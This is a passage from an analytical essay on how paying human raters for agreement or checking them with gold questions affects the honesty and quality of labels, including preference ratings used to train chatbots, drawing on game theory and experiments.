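If a rater who prefers B expects B to be popular, they lose no pay by reporting it, and the raters who prefer A now have a reason to misreport. Honesty also pays when raters mostly agree. If 90 percent of raters prefer the favorite, a rater who guessed that A was the favorite but then finds that they prefer B should conclude that their guess was probably wrong. A rater who prefers B gains by reporting A only if they were more than 70 percent sure beforehand that A was the favorite when majorities are 70 percent, or more than 90 percent sure when majorities are 90 percent.

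Comparing each rater with more people makes the problem worse. The chance that A wins a majority among three peers is 57.5 percent, and in a very large group it approaches 63.2 percent, because individual exceptions matter less. The advantage of reporting A then rises from 7 cents to 18. A requester who collects more ratings per item to make the majority more reliable also makes it easier to guess.

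At these prices, every answer in the original example loses money on average. A rater who prefers B loses about 11 cents by reporting A and about 19 cents by reporting B. Even a rater who prefers A loses about 4 cents by reporting it. A rater breaks even only if the chance of a match is at least 71 percent, so the requester would have to add a flat fee. The fee is the same for both answers, so it doesn't affect which one pays better, but without it raters would avoid the task. This fits with the Mechanical Turk raters who avoided long or vague tasks.

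### When everyone reports the expected answer

So far the peers have been honest, but they face the same payments. If some of those who prefer B report A instead, the expected gain from reporting A grows even larger for the rest. In the original example, if only one in twenty of them does so, the advantage of reporting A rises above 10 cents, and the rater who valued honesty at 10 cents also reports A. If half of them do it, the advantage is 39 cents. If all of them do, a peer is certain to report A, and honestly reporting B costs a rater the full 70 cents.

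At that point no rater can gain by changing their answer alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium. Raters can reach it without talking to one another, and some of them may dislike the answer they all give. "Everyone reports B" is also an equilibrium, so what raters report depends on the answer they expect from one another, which may not be the one most of them prefer.

Raters can earn the most by ignoring the quality of the replies. Suppose they all agree to choose the longer reply. They then match every time and earn 20 cents per item. If they instead answered honestly, and 70 percent of them preferred the favorite, two raters would match only 58 percent of the time and lose an average of 9 cents. Raters who chose the longer reply would have perfect agreement scores, but their answers would show only which reply was longer.

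Game theorists call equilibria like this uninformative. Frongillo and colleagues note that under output agreement, raters who all give the same report always earn the maximum payment. Waggoner and Chen show that practically any payment rule that checks raters only against one another has uninformative equilibria. A requester can still make them less attractive. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes payments under which honesty earns more than any other equilibrium.

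### Why matching can also reward careful work

The best argument for output agreement is that raters have to coordinate on something, and the item itself is often the most obvious choice. The ESP game, an online game from 2003, made this argument convincing. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes how the game paired strangers at random and showed them the same image. Each player typed words until both had typed the same one, then the pair moved on to the next image. They had two and a half minutes for fifteen images and earned points for every match.

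The ESP Game told players only to "think like each other", not to describe the image. They couldn't communicate and knew nothing about each other, so the easiest way to match was to type something related to the image they could both see. The resulting words were good enough to use for image search. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reports that at least 200,000 unpaid players had produced more than 50 million labels by July 2008.

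The players could have cheated by agreeing to type "a" for every image. Von Ahn and Dabbish made this difficult by pairing people at random and checking that partners had different internet addresses. If too many pairs began matching suspiciously fast, the game could also pair players with recordings of earlier, honest games. A large group of paid raters who don't know one another would also find it hard to agree on a code.

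The same argument applies to effort. Suppose that 90 percent of careful raters answer correctly, and that nobody can guess the answer without reading. Two careful raters match 82 percent of the time, while someone who clicks at random matches a careful rater half the time. With the payments from the condolence example, reading earns a rater about 22 cents more per item, on average, than clicking at random. If that doesn't cover the time reading takes, the requester can double the reward and the penalty, which doubles the value of reading without making dishonesty any more attractive. Miller and colleagues use this kind of scaling to encourage effort in their own payment rule.

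In the condolence example, reading the replies doesn't raise a rater's pay. A rater who can see at a glance which reply is secular, and always picks it, matches an honest peer 62 percent of the time. One who reads both replies and reports an honest preference matches only 58 percent of the time. Reading both and then choosing the answer more likely to match also gives 62 percent, because that answer is always the secular one. Doubling the payments doesn't help, because reading would still add nothing to the rater's pay. When a payment rule rewards dissenters for misreporting, it also rewards all raters for not reading, so it encourages the careless work it was meant to catch.

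### What experts know and others don't

Even when a question has a correct answer, raters may do better by giving a less informative one. Waggoner and Chen describe an ESP game player who recognizes a woodcock in a picture but types "bird", because a partner may not know what a woodcock is. They prove that output agreement can reliably get raters to report what is common knowledge among them, meaning what they all know, all know that they all know, and so on. They also prove that no payment rule can guarantee more without assuming something about what the raters know.

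Jain and Parkes reached a similar conclusion about the game itself. In their model, each player decides how hard to think and then which words to type first. Players who think harder come up with rarer words as well as common ones. All matches earn the same points, and faster matches leave more time for other images. They found that making little effort and typing the most common words first is an equilibrium, and is also the best response to a partner who makes an effort. Both results hold even though thinking harder carries no penalty in the model.

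The game's designers had expected some of this and made a word taboo for an image once a pair had agreed on it, so later pairs had to find something more specific. Google's version also gave more points for descriptive words. Neither change solved the problem, according to a 2008 experiment that Jain and Parkes cite. Weber and colleagues wrote a program that guessed the next label from the taboo words alone, without using the image. It agreed with a human player 81 percent of the time on images that had at least one taboo word. If an image already had the label "guy", for example, "man" was a good guess. So a match was much weaker evidence than it seemed that either player had looked carefully at the image.

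Paying raters to agree can produce worse results than vague labels. Waggoner and Chen construct a case in which two people both give an answer they know is wrong. Their example uses abstract symbols, but photos of birds can illustrate it. Suppose that 40 percent of the photos show crows, 35 percent show ravens that only an expert would recognize, and 25 percent show ravens that anyone would recognize. The expert can always tell a raven from a crow, but doesn't know which ravens a novice would recognize. When the novice is unsure, the bird is slightly more likely to be a crow, so the novice says crow.

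When the expert sees a raven, there is a 58 percent chance that the photo is a difficult one and the novice will say crow, so the expert says crow too. The expert therefore says crow for every photo. A novice who works this out will say crow even when the bird is obviously a raven. Both then label every photo a crow, although 60 percent of the birds are ravens.

Few people would reason through all of these steps, but the expert needs only the first one. A rater who notices a subtle factual error in a chatbot's reply is in the same position. If most raters will miss the error and choose that reply for its clear layout, the rater can expect to earn less by reporting the better reply. The argument for output agreement therefore holds only if there is a correct answer and most of the other raters can find it.

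### Which tasks reward honesty

How much a rater's own view reveals about other raters' views depends on how subjective the question is. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) design a payment rule for comparisons, including those used to train chatbots, that assumes raters are alike before they see the items. They consider this assumption reasonable for judging the quality of chatbot replies, where they expect wide agreement, but not for polarized questions such as politics. They note that even under their more sophisticated rule, a rater who wants a phone with the newest features might gain by misreporting if the payment depends on the answers of two people who want a cheap, simple one.

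Chen and colleagues seem too confident about chatbot replies, given how often the raters in MultiPref made opposite choices. But their assumption that raters are alike, in their sense, can still hold when raters differ unpredictably from one item to the next. It fails when the same people keep ending up in the minority, as religious raters might whenever a question touches on grief, family or death.

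A rater also has to know, or think they know, what the majority prefers. If the two condolences seem equally likely to be the favorite, the rater does better by answering honestly. This uncertainty protects raters from the pressure to conform on new or unusual items, but requesters can accidentally remove it when they add examples to the instructions or explain why they rejected an answer. Raters can also ask a chatbot which reply most people would prefer, and the persuasion study suggests its guess could be quite good.

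Some requesters deliberately reveal the expected answer. For InstructGPT, a 2022 project in which OpenAI trained language models on human preferences, the researchers wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. They also screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with 75 percent as a soft cutoff. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes their explanation that "we are aligning to our preferences". A rater who set aside their own taste to match the researchers was doing what the researchers had asked for, but the same behavior would distort a dataset meant to show what the public wants.

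A larger penalty increases both what an honest dissenter loses and what a careful rater gains by reading an item with a clear answer, but it doesn't change which answer pays better. A large penalty may therefore improve the labels for photos of animals while distorting those for condolences. A flat fee with no penalty removes the financial reason to misreport, but also the financial reason to read the items.

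Feedback on past matches can turn a small incentive to conform into a lasting habit. When there are only two possible answers, a rater who learns that they didn't match also learns what the other rater said, which makes a spiral of silence possible.

Frongillo and colleagues show how this could happen when raters hold opinions in degrees but must give a yes-or-no answer. Suppose raters privately score how harmful a reply is, on a scale where the average is 0, and should mark it as harmful if it scores above 0.1. A rater who scores a reply at 0.11 should mark it. But other people's scores tend to be closer to the average, so the chance that a peer also scores it above the cutoff is only about 48 percent, and the rater is more likely to match the peer by leaving it unmarked. Once raters stop marking such replies, the effective cutoff rises to perhaps 0.13. The same reasoning then applies to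 replies just above 0.13, and the cutoff keeps rising until nobody marks anything.

In their basic model, where opinions follow a bell curve, only a cutoff at exactly the average avoids this drift, and any error starts it. When opinions cluster around several values, the cutoff can sometimes stay in place. The model also assumes that a few raters at a time notice what pays and adjust, which real raters might do slowly or not at all. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) found that the outcome depends on how people learn. They prove that no payment rule of the kind they study can lead every pair of reasonably successful learners to honesty, although their proof relies on two raters who fix their answers in advance. Under a rule that also penalizes matches between answers to unrelated items, some simple kinds of learner become honest.

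A requester could slow the drift by not telling raters when they matched the majority, but a rater who has misread the guidelines needs that information to improve.

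## What experiments show about raters paid to agree

The incentive calculation assumes that raters work out which answer pays better and will give it for a few cents, but real people may do neither. Researchers have proposed more than 25 payment rules meant to reward honesty, but the evidence that these rules change what people report is limited and mostly weak. Many of the experiments use questions with a right answer, so their results may not hold for preference ratings.

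### Lying about candy

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people paid to match one another stay honest. They recruited players on Mechanical Turk and told them a Halloween story. A group of children visits one of two houses without knowing which. M&M's make up 20 percent of the candies at one house and 70 percent at the other, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one candy. A clown then asks the children what they got and pays each child based on how the answers compare.

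The players took the part of the children, in groups of three or four, for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to one another, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier answers. Each player earned a dollar for participating, plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50.

One version used plain output agreement, paying a player $1.50 for matching another player chosen at random and 10 cents for a mismatch. A player with a gummy bear should think it 66 percent likely that another player has one too, and a player with M&M's should think it 59 percent likely that another has M&M's. Every player should therefore expect to earn the most by being honest, as long as the others are honest, whereas a rater who prefers the religious condolence may expect to be outvoted.

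About a third of the players began honestly. By the last round, the whole group was honest in fewer than 4 percent of games, and in 36 percent everyone claimed gummy bears whatever they had received. Gummy bears made up 55 percent of all candies, and that small majority was enough for players to coordinate on one answer. They explained afterwards that they had chosen gummy bears deliberately once they realized the other players were more likely to have them. Players who all gave the same answer earned $1.50 a round, compared with an average of 98 cents for an honest group.

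Gao and colleagues tried three other payment rules. One paid more for matching on M&M's than on gummy bears. The other two, for groups of four, paid a player most for agreeing with exactly two of the other three players and less when all four agreed.

| Payment rule | Games that settled on answers unrelated to the candies | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|
| All matches pay the same | 36% | under 4% |
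| Matching on M&M's pays more | about 46% | 5% at most |
| Unanimity pays 80 cents | under 5% | none |
| Unanimity pays 15 cents | under 2% | none |

The last two rules stopped players from all giving the same answer, but only 20 and 16 percent of players, respectively, told the truth throughout. When unanimity paid 80 cents, more than half answered almost at random, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the rule rewarded.

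Another 411 people played alone and received 90 cents a round whatever they claimed. Two thirds of them were honest in every round.

Payment may not explain all of this large difference. The players on flat pay also never saw anyone else's answers, and the researchers ran the versions one after another instead of assigning players to them at random. The instructions also made it clear that players could claim either candy, and the candy was imaginary, so misreporting caused them almost none of the discomfort Kuran describes. A rater who cares about religious consolation would probably feel some.

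Scoring people's answers against those of their peers can also bring out unpopular answers. Gao and colleagues cite a survey by John and colleagues (2012), who asked psychologists whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. More of them admitted it under the Bayesian truth serum, a rule that rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. An unpopular answer can pay well under that rule, which is rare under output agreement.

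### The obvious word first

*Rethinking the ESP Game* (Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber, 2009) describes the program that guessed labels in the ESP game without using the image. It played 205 games with human partners and matched them on 69 percent of 1,335 images. Nearly all of those matches were on images that already had taboo words. The published percentages imply that it matched its partners on only about one in ten of the roughly 230 images without taboo words.

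The program also measured how predictable the human players' own words were. The first word a player typed for an image was the easiest to predict, and each later word was harder. The program gave a typical fifth word only about an eighth of the probability it gave a typical first word. So the players knew less obvious words but tried the obvious ones first.

Google gave 50 to 150 points for a match, with more for specific words, but the extra points made little difference to the best way to play. When Robertson and colleagues set the program to aim for points instead of matches, its first choice of word stayed the same 95 percent of the time.

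None of this proves that the scoring caused the obvious labels, because nobody labeled the same images without a partner. Obvious words may be the first that come to mind anyway.

### When the task has a right answer

In other experiments, scoring people on agreement improved their work. In *Systematic Analysis of Output Agreement Games*, Huang and Fu (2012) had 150 people on Mechanical Turk rate 20 pairs of sentences from 0 to 5 on how similar the two were in meaning. For example, if one sentence says John is a witness and not a suspect, and the other says only that he is no longer a suspect, the right answer is 3, because the second leaves out something important.

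The researchers divided the workers into five groups of 30. One group used a plain form. Another learned after each answer how close it was to an earlier worker's. A third got the same feedback but believed it came from a live partner. The last two groups got the same two kinds of feedback and also played for points. They earned five points for an exact match and more for several in a row, and lost five if they were more than one step away. The points couldn't be exchanged for money, but the best players appeared on a leaderboard.

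On the plain form, 59 percent of answers came within one point of the reference answer. Feedback alone raised this to 62 percent and an apparent partner to 64 percent, but either increase could have been due to chance. The groups playing for points reached 69 percent without an apparent partner and 68 percent with one. The penalties don't seem to have discouraged people, either. Eleven of the 30 people who had both points and a partner said they would love to do the task again for free, compared with two of the 30 who used the plain form.

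The workers don't seem to have improved by copying. Some happened to get feedback based on poor answers, and their work was no worse. Huang and Fu think workers improved because they knew someone would evaluate their answers. A follow-up experiment supports this, because workers also did better when they received no score and knew only that their answers would become the standard for judging others. If Huang and Fu are right, a requester might get much of the benefit without paying anyone to agree. In the same follow-up, however, scoring workers against one another led to even better work than scoring them against an answer key.

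Huang and Fu's measure of quality makes it hard to tell whether workers read more carefully or got better at guessing the usual answer, since either would have counted as an improvement. Each reference answer was an average of five earlier workers' ratings. The researchers also left out five of the 20 sentence pairs because the most common answer among their 150 workers wasn't the one closest to the reference, though they report similar results with all 20. For sentence similarity, reading carefully and guessing the usual answer may lead to much the same ratings. The researchers doubt whether the method would work for tasks with less clear answers, such as labeling images.

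A 2011 experiment compared social and financial incentives, including a penalty for disagreeing with others, for people who analyzed content online. Accuracy improved when a scheme asked people to think about how their peers would respond and tied money to the result, although accuracy depended a good deal on how hard the question was. Thinking about one's peers could also lead a rater to report the wrong condolence, but for a question of fact, the answer most people are likely to give is often correct.

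### When the guess is what researchers want

To learn what people expect others to say, some economists pay participants to match one another's answers. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced the method in 2013. Participants read about someone who can share money with a stranger, then rate how socially appropriate each possible split would be. They earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one in their session. A participant who privately sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money should still call it inappropriate if most people would.

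The method is useful only if people do more than report their own opinions. Zvonimir Bašić and Eugenio Verrina later asked people for their personal view of what was right and for their guess at the shared view. The two answers differed across several economic games, and each helped predict what people then did with real money.

A requester who pays for matching answers about the condolences offers nearly the same incentive as Krupka and Weber, but may read the result as a survey of what people like. But economists ask participants to guess the common view, whereas requesters ask raters to choose the better reply, and some raters will do so even if they lose money by it. The experiments therefore show that people can tell the two questions apart, but not how many raters would guess the common view for money instead of choosing the reply they think is better.

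### Judges who are judged on agreement

Figure skating judges are in a similar position to raters, because no answer key exists for a skater's performance and officials check the judges against one another. Lee (2004), in *Extreme Sports Evaluation*, argues that this makes judges avoid scores that stand out. They have good reason to, because judges who stray far from the panel don't get assigned to future competitions, according to the account of Lee's later work in Cheng and Gonzalez's *Difficulty Bias in Figure Skating*. A rater with a low agreement score may likewise lose access to work.

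Lee followed individual judges from one score to the next and found that they adjusted their scores to reach a certain level of agreement with the panel. A judge who had already differed from the panel on one skater, for instance, would have reason to stay closer to the panel's likely score on the next. Lee also used a 2003 rule change, when skating introduced anonymous scores and random selection of judges, and found that the spread of scores depended on how officials assessed the judges. Lee estimates that agreement removed at least 14 percent of the information in the scores.

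These were experienced judges at real competitions, so the evidence is more convincing than a game about candy. But the judges weren't randomly assigned to the old or new rules, and the 2003 reform changed more than one thing at once. A skating judge can also hide a dissenting opinion by adjusting a score slightly, while a rater choosing between two replies can only conform by picking the other reply. Fewer raters may take that bigger step, but each one who does removes a whole dissenting answer from the data. On projects that let raters call a reply slightly better or declare a tie, they can make small adjustments much as skating judges do.

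Judges may also conform when nothing is at stake. In several artistic sports, they learn their colleagues' scores after each performance and before the next. *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping* (Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues, 2006) tested experimentally whether this makes their scores more similar. In a similar experiment, 23 certified Flemish gymnastics judges sat in panels of up to five and scored 30 filmed vaults. The experiment varied whether panel members learned each other's scores, separately for the first 15 vaults and the last 15.

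During the first 15 vaults, scores varied less within the panels that had feedback, and those judges' scores stayed closer together afterwards, even when the feedback stopped. The researchers concluded that the judges had used one another's scores to settle their own doubts, not out of a fear of standing out, which should have faded once the scores were private again. With so few judges, each combination of conditions can have had only a panel or two, so one unusual panel could have affected the result considerably.

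In judo, two judges who disagree with the referee's score have to correct it publicly, and the referee has higher status than they do. *Judges in judo conform to the referee because of the reactive feedback system* reports an experiment that traces the judges' conformity to this arrangement. The arrangement is more like the "consensus meetings" at GlobalLogic than like rating alone at home.

Bringing scores closer together doesn't always destroy information, because some outlying scores are biased. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) analyzed 29,383 scores by experts who sometimes judged people from their own country. When every score counted, the experts gave their compatriots significantly higher marks. When the panel left out the most extreme scores, this favoritism was generally too small to detect. Leaving out extreme scores makes exaggeration less useful without punishing the judge. But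 if the requester wants to know what people prefer, a rater who regularly prefers religious condolences is providing that information, unlike a judge who inflates a compatriot's score.

### The missing experiment on chatbot replies

No experiment published in 2026 or earlier seems to have randomly varied agreement-based pay or feedback while people compared chatbot replies. Some recent work comes close, such as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which analyzes in theory a bonus for raters whose average agreement is high enough. In its model, the chance that a rater's answer agrees is (1 + *cη*)/2, where *η* is the rater's effort and *c* is a positive constant. A rater who makes no effort agrees half the time, and more effort always brings more agreement. The formula doesn't allow for a rater who works carefully but often disagrees, so such a rater would look like one who isn't trying.

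*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports an experiment in which ninety raters on Prolific judged seven ordinary pairs of replies along with two gold questions. They earned a bonus of half their base pay if they got the gold questions right. The bonus rewarded them for matching the requester's answers on those two questions, but gave them no reason to match other raters on the remaining seven.

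The experiments in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed people's training instead of their pay. Participants compared short stretches of play in a simple grid game. Some first learned to judge a stretch by the rewards it collected, others by how far it fell short of the best possible play, and a control group learned neither rule. The researchers wanted people's choices to conform to the rule they had learned, not to other raters' choices, and tested whether they did.

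### A test that a project could run on its own raters

A project with a pool of raters could run the missing experiment. It might take 200 pairs of replies on which earlier raters, paid a flat rate, had split about 70 to 30. It would randomly assign new raters to one of two payment rules, show each of them 20 of the pairs, and ask which reply they personally prefer. One group would earn 20 cents for each match with another randomly chosen rater and nothing for a mismatch. Honest raters would match 58 percent of the time and earn about 12 cents per pair, so the other group should get a flat 12 cents per pair.

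The outcome to compare is how often raters choose the minority answer, which is the reply that the earlier raters liked less. The minority has to be defined from the earlier ratings because conforming raters could change which reply is more popular in the new data.

Suppose that 30 percent of answers on flat pay are minority answers and that paying for agreement lowers this to 24 percent. A project that wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, needs about

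(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 855

independent ratings in each group. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 to the 80 percent chance.

Twenty ratings by the same person aren't independent, though. Someone who sides with the minority on one pair is probably a little more likely to do so on another. If this correlation is 0.05, the project needs 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times as many ratings. That makes about 1,670 ratings, or 84 raters, in each group. Paying both groups would cost about $400.

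The next table shows how the number changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Raters per group |
|---|---|
| Fall from 30% to 24%, 20 ratings each, correlation 0.05 | 84 |
| 100 ratings each | 51 |
| Correlation 0.20 | 206 |
| Fall from 30% to 27% | 347 |

Asking each rater for more answers helps only up to a point. At a correlation of 0.05, the project needs at least 43 people per group, however many pairs they judge. The correlation could be much higher than 0.05 if the same people are repeatedly in the minority. A project should estimate the correlation from its existing ratings before deciding how many people to recruit.

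A fall in minority answers wouldn't prove conformity, because some of those answers come from people who click at random, and agreement-based pay might make them read. Suppose that attentive raters split 76 to 24. Random clickers would have to supply 23 percent of all answers to raise the minority share to 30 percent. If agreement-based pay then made them all attentive, the share would fall to 24 percent without any conformity.

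The project can check for this by mixing in pairs with a clear answer, such as a sensible reply and an off-topic one. If 23 percent of answers under flat pay came from random clicking, raters would get about 88 percent of these pairs right, compared with nearly 100 percent if everyone was reading. If the minority share drops by six points but accuracy on the clear pairs hardly changes, greater care probably doesn't explain the drop.

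Some pairs should also contain a factual mistake that most people overlook. More careful raters should catch it more often, but raters trying to match the others have a reason to ignore it. A requester who checked only the obvious cases could miss this loss of accuracy.

The project should also find out which answer raters expect from one another. It should ask a separate group that only guesses what others will choose, because people who also give their own answers tend to assume that others share their preferences, and the 2011 experiment suggests that thinking about their peers can change those answers. The most useful pairs are those where this group guesses wrong. If people expect the longer reply to be popular but the earlier raters preferred the shorter one, conformity would push answers towards the longer reply and increase the share of minority answers, so the project has to analyze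 these pairs separately.

Some raters may quit when they learn how the bonus works, and this selection effect could be mistaken for conformity. To detect it, the project could have everyone judge a few pairs for flat pay before explaining the payment rule, then compare the early answers of raters who stay with those of raters who leave.

Neither group should learn whether its answers matched, since the gymnastics judges seem to have conformed because of feedback alone. A project that normally gives its raters feedback could add two more groups, one under each payment rule, and tell those raters whether their answers matched. With 84 raters per group, the experiment would then need 336 people instead of 168.

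Even a well-run version of this test would probably understate the pressure on some raters. They risk only missing a 20-cent bonus, while on a real project an outlying answer can count towards a suspension. A project could raise the bonus to see whether larger stakes change more answers, but it could hardly justify threatening to suspend raters for an experiment.

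## Gold questions and entry tests

A requester can use gold questions to check raters against an answer key instead of against one another. The requester can put these questions in an entry test, or mix them with ordinary items so that raters don't know which answers will be checked. Raters then have no reason to guess what their peers will say, but they may have a reason to guess what the requester thinks. The strength of that reason depends on choices that can look like routine administration when a project starts.

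### Choosing the questions and writing the key

Some questions have answers that nobody can honestly dispute. *CounterCount* (2026), a study of how AI models count things in images, required candidates to pass a ten-image test in which six images showed an unusual number of something. If a picture shows a dog with five legs, someone who assumes that it has four will answer wrongly, which is good evidence that they didn't look.

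A question about chatbot replies can work the same way. Besides their survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected a preference dataset from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. During training, 9.4 percent of the tasks were tests in which only one reply was relevant to the prompt. For example, if the user wanted an essay for a school science project, one reply was an essay and the others were about a cruise, a recipe and a joke. Religious and secular raters should both choose the essay. The researchers removed anyone who failed two of these tests.

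Such questions are so easy that a rater can pass them without reading carefully. The project therefore also asked raters to explain their choices, and auditors judged a sample of the explanations for quality. An auditor can recognize a thoughtful reason for a choice they wouldn't have made, although some may mark down reasons they dislike. Raters also had to write their explanations in English, even in France and Brazil. This may have kept out people whose opinions differed from those of the raters who took part, even though the requirement had nothing to do with opinions.

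*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favor their own replies, used a harder kind of test. The researchers altered replies so that they deserved low scores on a particular quality, and removed raters who repeatedly missed this. A more experienced team also scored 210 replies, and the ordinary raters matched those scores 91 percent of the time on average. The researchers used this comparison to estimate the quality of the data, apparently without removing anyone for it. A requester can learn a lot from raters' disagreement with experts without dismissing raters for it.

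*D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday dilemmas in which values conflict, accepted only annotators who matched experts' answers on 50 items with a kappa of at least 0.75. Candidates also needed a master's degree and "no obvious value biases". Experts may well be able to write a defensible answer key for items that ask which value a choice expresses. But if an item asks which choice is better, the key is itself a value judgment, and a candidate can fail by having different values.

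Requesters can easily miss bias in the answer key they use to screen raters. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a set of questions for people who document datasets, asks whether they gave some perspectives priority and how they sought those perspectives out. The documentation of Meta's image dataset, *FACET* (2023), answers similar questions by stating that no perspective had priority and that raters with a consistent bias probably wouldn't have been accurate enough to finish training. That is reassuring only if the training key was unbiased, because a rater who consistently avoided a bias in the key would have failed too.

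### How many questions to include

Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2016), in *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers*, describe 10 to 30 percent gold questions as the usual practice on Mechanical Turk and similar platforms. CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing company, recommended one gold question in every five and a minimum accuracy of 80 percent. Three research teams that collected labels for the same kind of language task chose quite different settings:

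| Share of gold questions | Minimum accuracy |
|---|---|
| 13% | 67% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 30% | 85% |

Researchers usually picked these numbers by "gut instinct", according to Bragg and colleagues. More gold questions help the requester estimate each rater's accuracy and notice when someone stops trying. But if 20 percent of the questions are gold, the requester spends a fifth of its labelling budget on testing. Raters who see the same gold questions often enough can also learn to recognize them. Some have written programs that answer those questions correctly and all others at random.

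Bragg and colleagues proposed testing each rater only as much as necessary. Their software tests a rater less often once it has strong evidence that the rater is good, and replaces raters who seem poor. In trials with Mechanical Turk data, it scored up to 111 percent higher than common fixed policies on a measure that rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones.

The software, however, classifies raters only as skillful or unskillful and as diligent or guessing, so it has no category for a careful dissenter. If the requester wants 90 percent accuracy, a correct answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts nine. A rater who matches the key 75 percent of the time is then worth 0.75 − 0.25 × 9, or −1.5 points per item, before the cost of paying them. The software should replace that rater as soon as its estimate of their accuracy is reliable enough, whatever their reasons for departing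 from the key.

### Where to set the pass mark

A strict pass mark on a short test can exclude people for a single mistake. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), candidates labelled German TikTok comments about immigrants. Some items were attention checks that told them which answers to select. One candidate got two out of three checks right, fell below the 80 percent pass mark and lost the job. Someone who gets each check right 95 percent of the time would fail a three-question test 14 percent of the time. The researchers also excluded a candidate who had passed the attention checks but disagreed with the others about which comments were negative.

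For this reason, *CounterCount* set its pass mark at 87.5 percent, which allows one mistake in eight questions. The researchers estimated that requiring a perfect score would have wrongly rejected about a fifth of the excellent raters.

Allowing for slips doesn't protect dissenters, because they don't miss questions by accident. Suppose a test has ten gold questions and a pass mark of eight. A rater who matches the key 95 percent of the time passes 98.8 percent of the time. A careful dissenter who matches it 75 percent of the time passes only 52.6 percent of the time. If dissenters made up 20 percent of the applicants, they make up 11.7 percent of those who pass:

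(0.2 × 0.526) / (0.2 × 0.526 + 0.8 × 0.988) = 11.7 percent.

If every gold question has an answer that both groups accept, both pass equally often and the dissenters' share stays at 20 percent.

This calculation assumes that dissenters are as likely to miss one question as any other. More realistically, they agree with the key on most questions and reject it on a few. Suppose that everyone slips 5 percent of the time, and that dissenters always choose the answer opposite to the key on the contested questions when they don't slip.

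| Contested questions out of ten | Dissenters who pass | Dissenters' share of the pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.8% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 93.2% | 19.1% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 2.5% |

An entry test with one contested question screens out few dissenters, but a test with three screens out nearly all of them. The test's author may not notice the difference, because a question rarely looks contested to someone who agrees with the majority.

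Some real tests are stricter. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), a study of AI judges, required candidates to score above 80 percent on ten examples, or at least nine right. Those who passed then chose the better of two chatbot replies, considering helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The examples were meant to show whether people followed the guidelines, and may all have had clear answers. If some didn't, a candidate with a 75 percent chance of matching the key on each example would have had a 24 percent chance of passing.

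A longer test doesn't help dissenters either. A dissenter who matches the key less often than the pass mark requires needs luck to stay, and more questions reduce the role of luck. On a project with 500 items, a fifth of them gold, a rater faces 100 gold questions. Someone who matches the key 75 percent of the time has only about a 15 percent chance of finishing at 80 percent or above.

The failure rate on an entry test doesn't measure how many people were dissenters. *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark about social norms, paid 350 people a dollar each to take an entry test, and 33 percent passed. The test checked whether they followed instructions, understood the terms, could write suitable answers and could identify the best action in a situation. Many of those who failed may have ignored the instructions, while others may have had different ideas about good manners.

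### Telling raters what they got wrong

In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, Le, Edmonds and colleagues describe a procedure in which raters are trained and then given occasional gold questions. Their answers can lead to notifications or rejection. A notification meant to correct a rater's misreading of a rule may also teach the rater what the requester likes.

Suppose a rater prefers religious condolences and has no idea which kind the requester favors. The rater assumes that a requester with a preference writes it into the key nine times out of ten. After choosing the religious reply on one gold question and being marked wrong, the rater should be 90 percent sure that the requester favors secular replies, and almost 99 percent sure after a second such question.

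That knowledge also affects how raters answer ordinary items. Since any item could be gold, the safest strategy is to choose the secular reply every time. Hidden gold questions discourage carelessness throughout a project for the same reason. The requester gets the reporting effect without anyone comparing the rater with other raters.

In 2016, Bragg and colleagues noted that most projects gave no feedback after an initial tutorial. Withholding feedback makes the answer key harder to learn, but a tutorial can teach a lot by itself. In *D2VBench*, candidates practised on simulated items while software compared their results and produced consistency reports. The final exam then partly measured how well they had learned the experts' way of judging. Teaching that way of judging is the purpose of training for a prescriptive task, but in a descriptive task the requester should explain only mistakes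 of fact or procedure and not correct matters of taste. Zhang, Milli and colleagues told their raters, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value."

### Letting raters explain themselves

*Eye of Judgement* (2025), a project that evaluated Russian-language chatbots, required candidates to score at least 0.7 for matching reference answers. When a candidate rated a reply differently from the reference, a supervisor read the candidate's comments to judge how serious the difference was. In those comments, candidates could at least explain why they had chosen the religious condolence, or point out an error in the reference answers.

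Reading explanations takes time, and a supervisor who helped write the key may be reluctant to change it. Raters who write well will probably win more often. A requester can reduce the work by looking first at gold questions that many otherwise accurate raters miss. If these raters give the same "wrong" answer, the question probably has a bad key or more than one reasonable answer, and the requester can drop it and restore the lost points. This check will miss questions that only a small minority answers differently.

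### Letting a reward model choose the gold questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* offers the most detailed recent proposal for preference datasets. It uses a principal-agent model, in which one party pays another whose effort it can't observe. The company offers base pay and a bonus, and the rater, who finds effort tiring, decides how hard to work. The company then estimates the rater's effort from the gold questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

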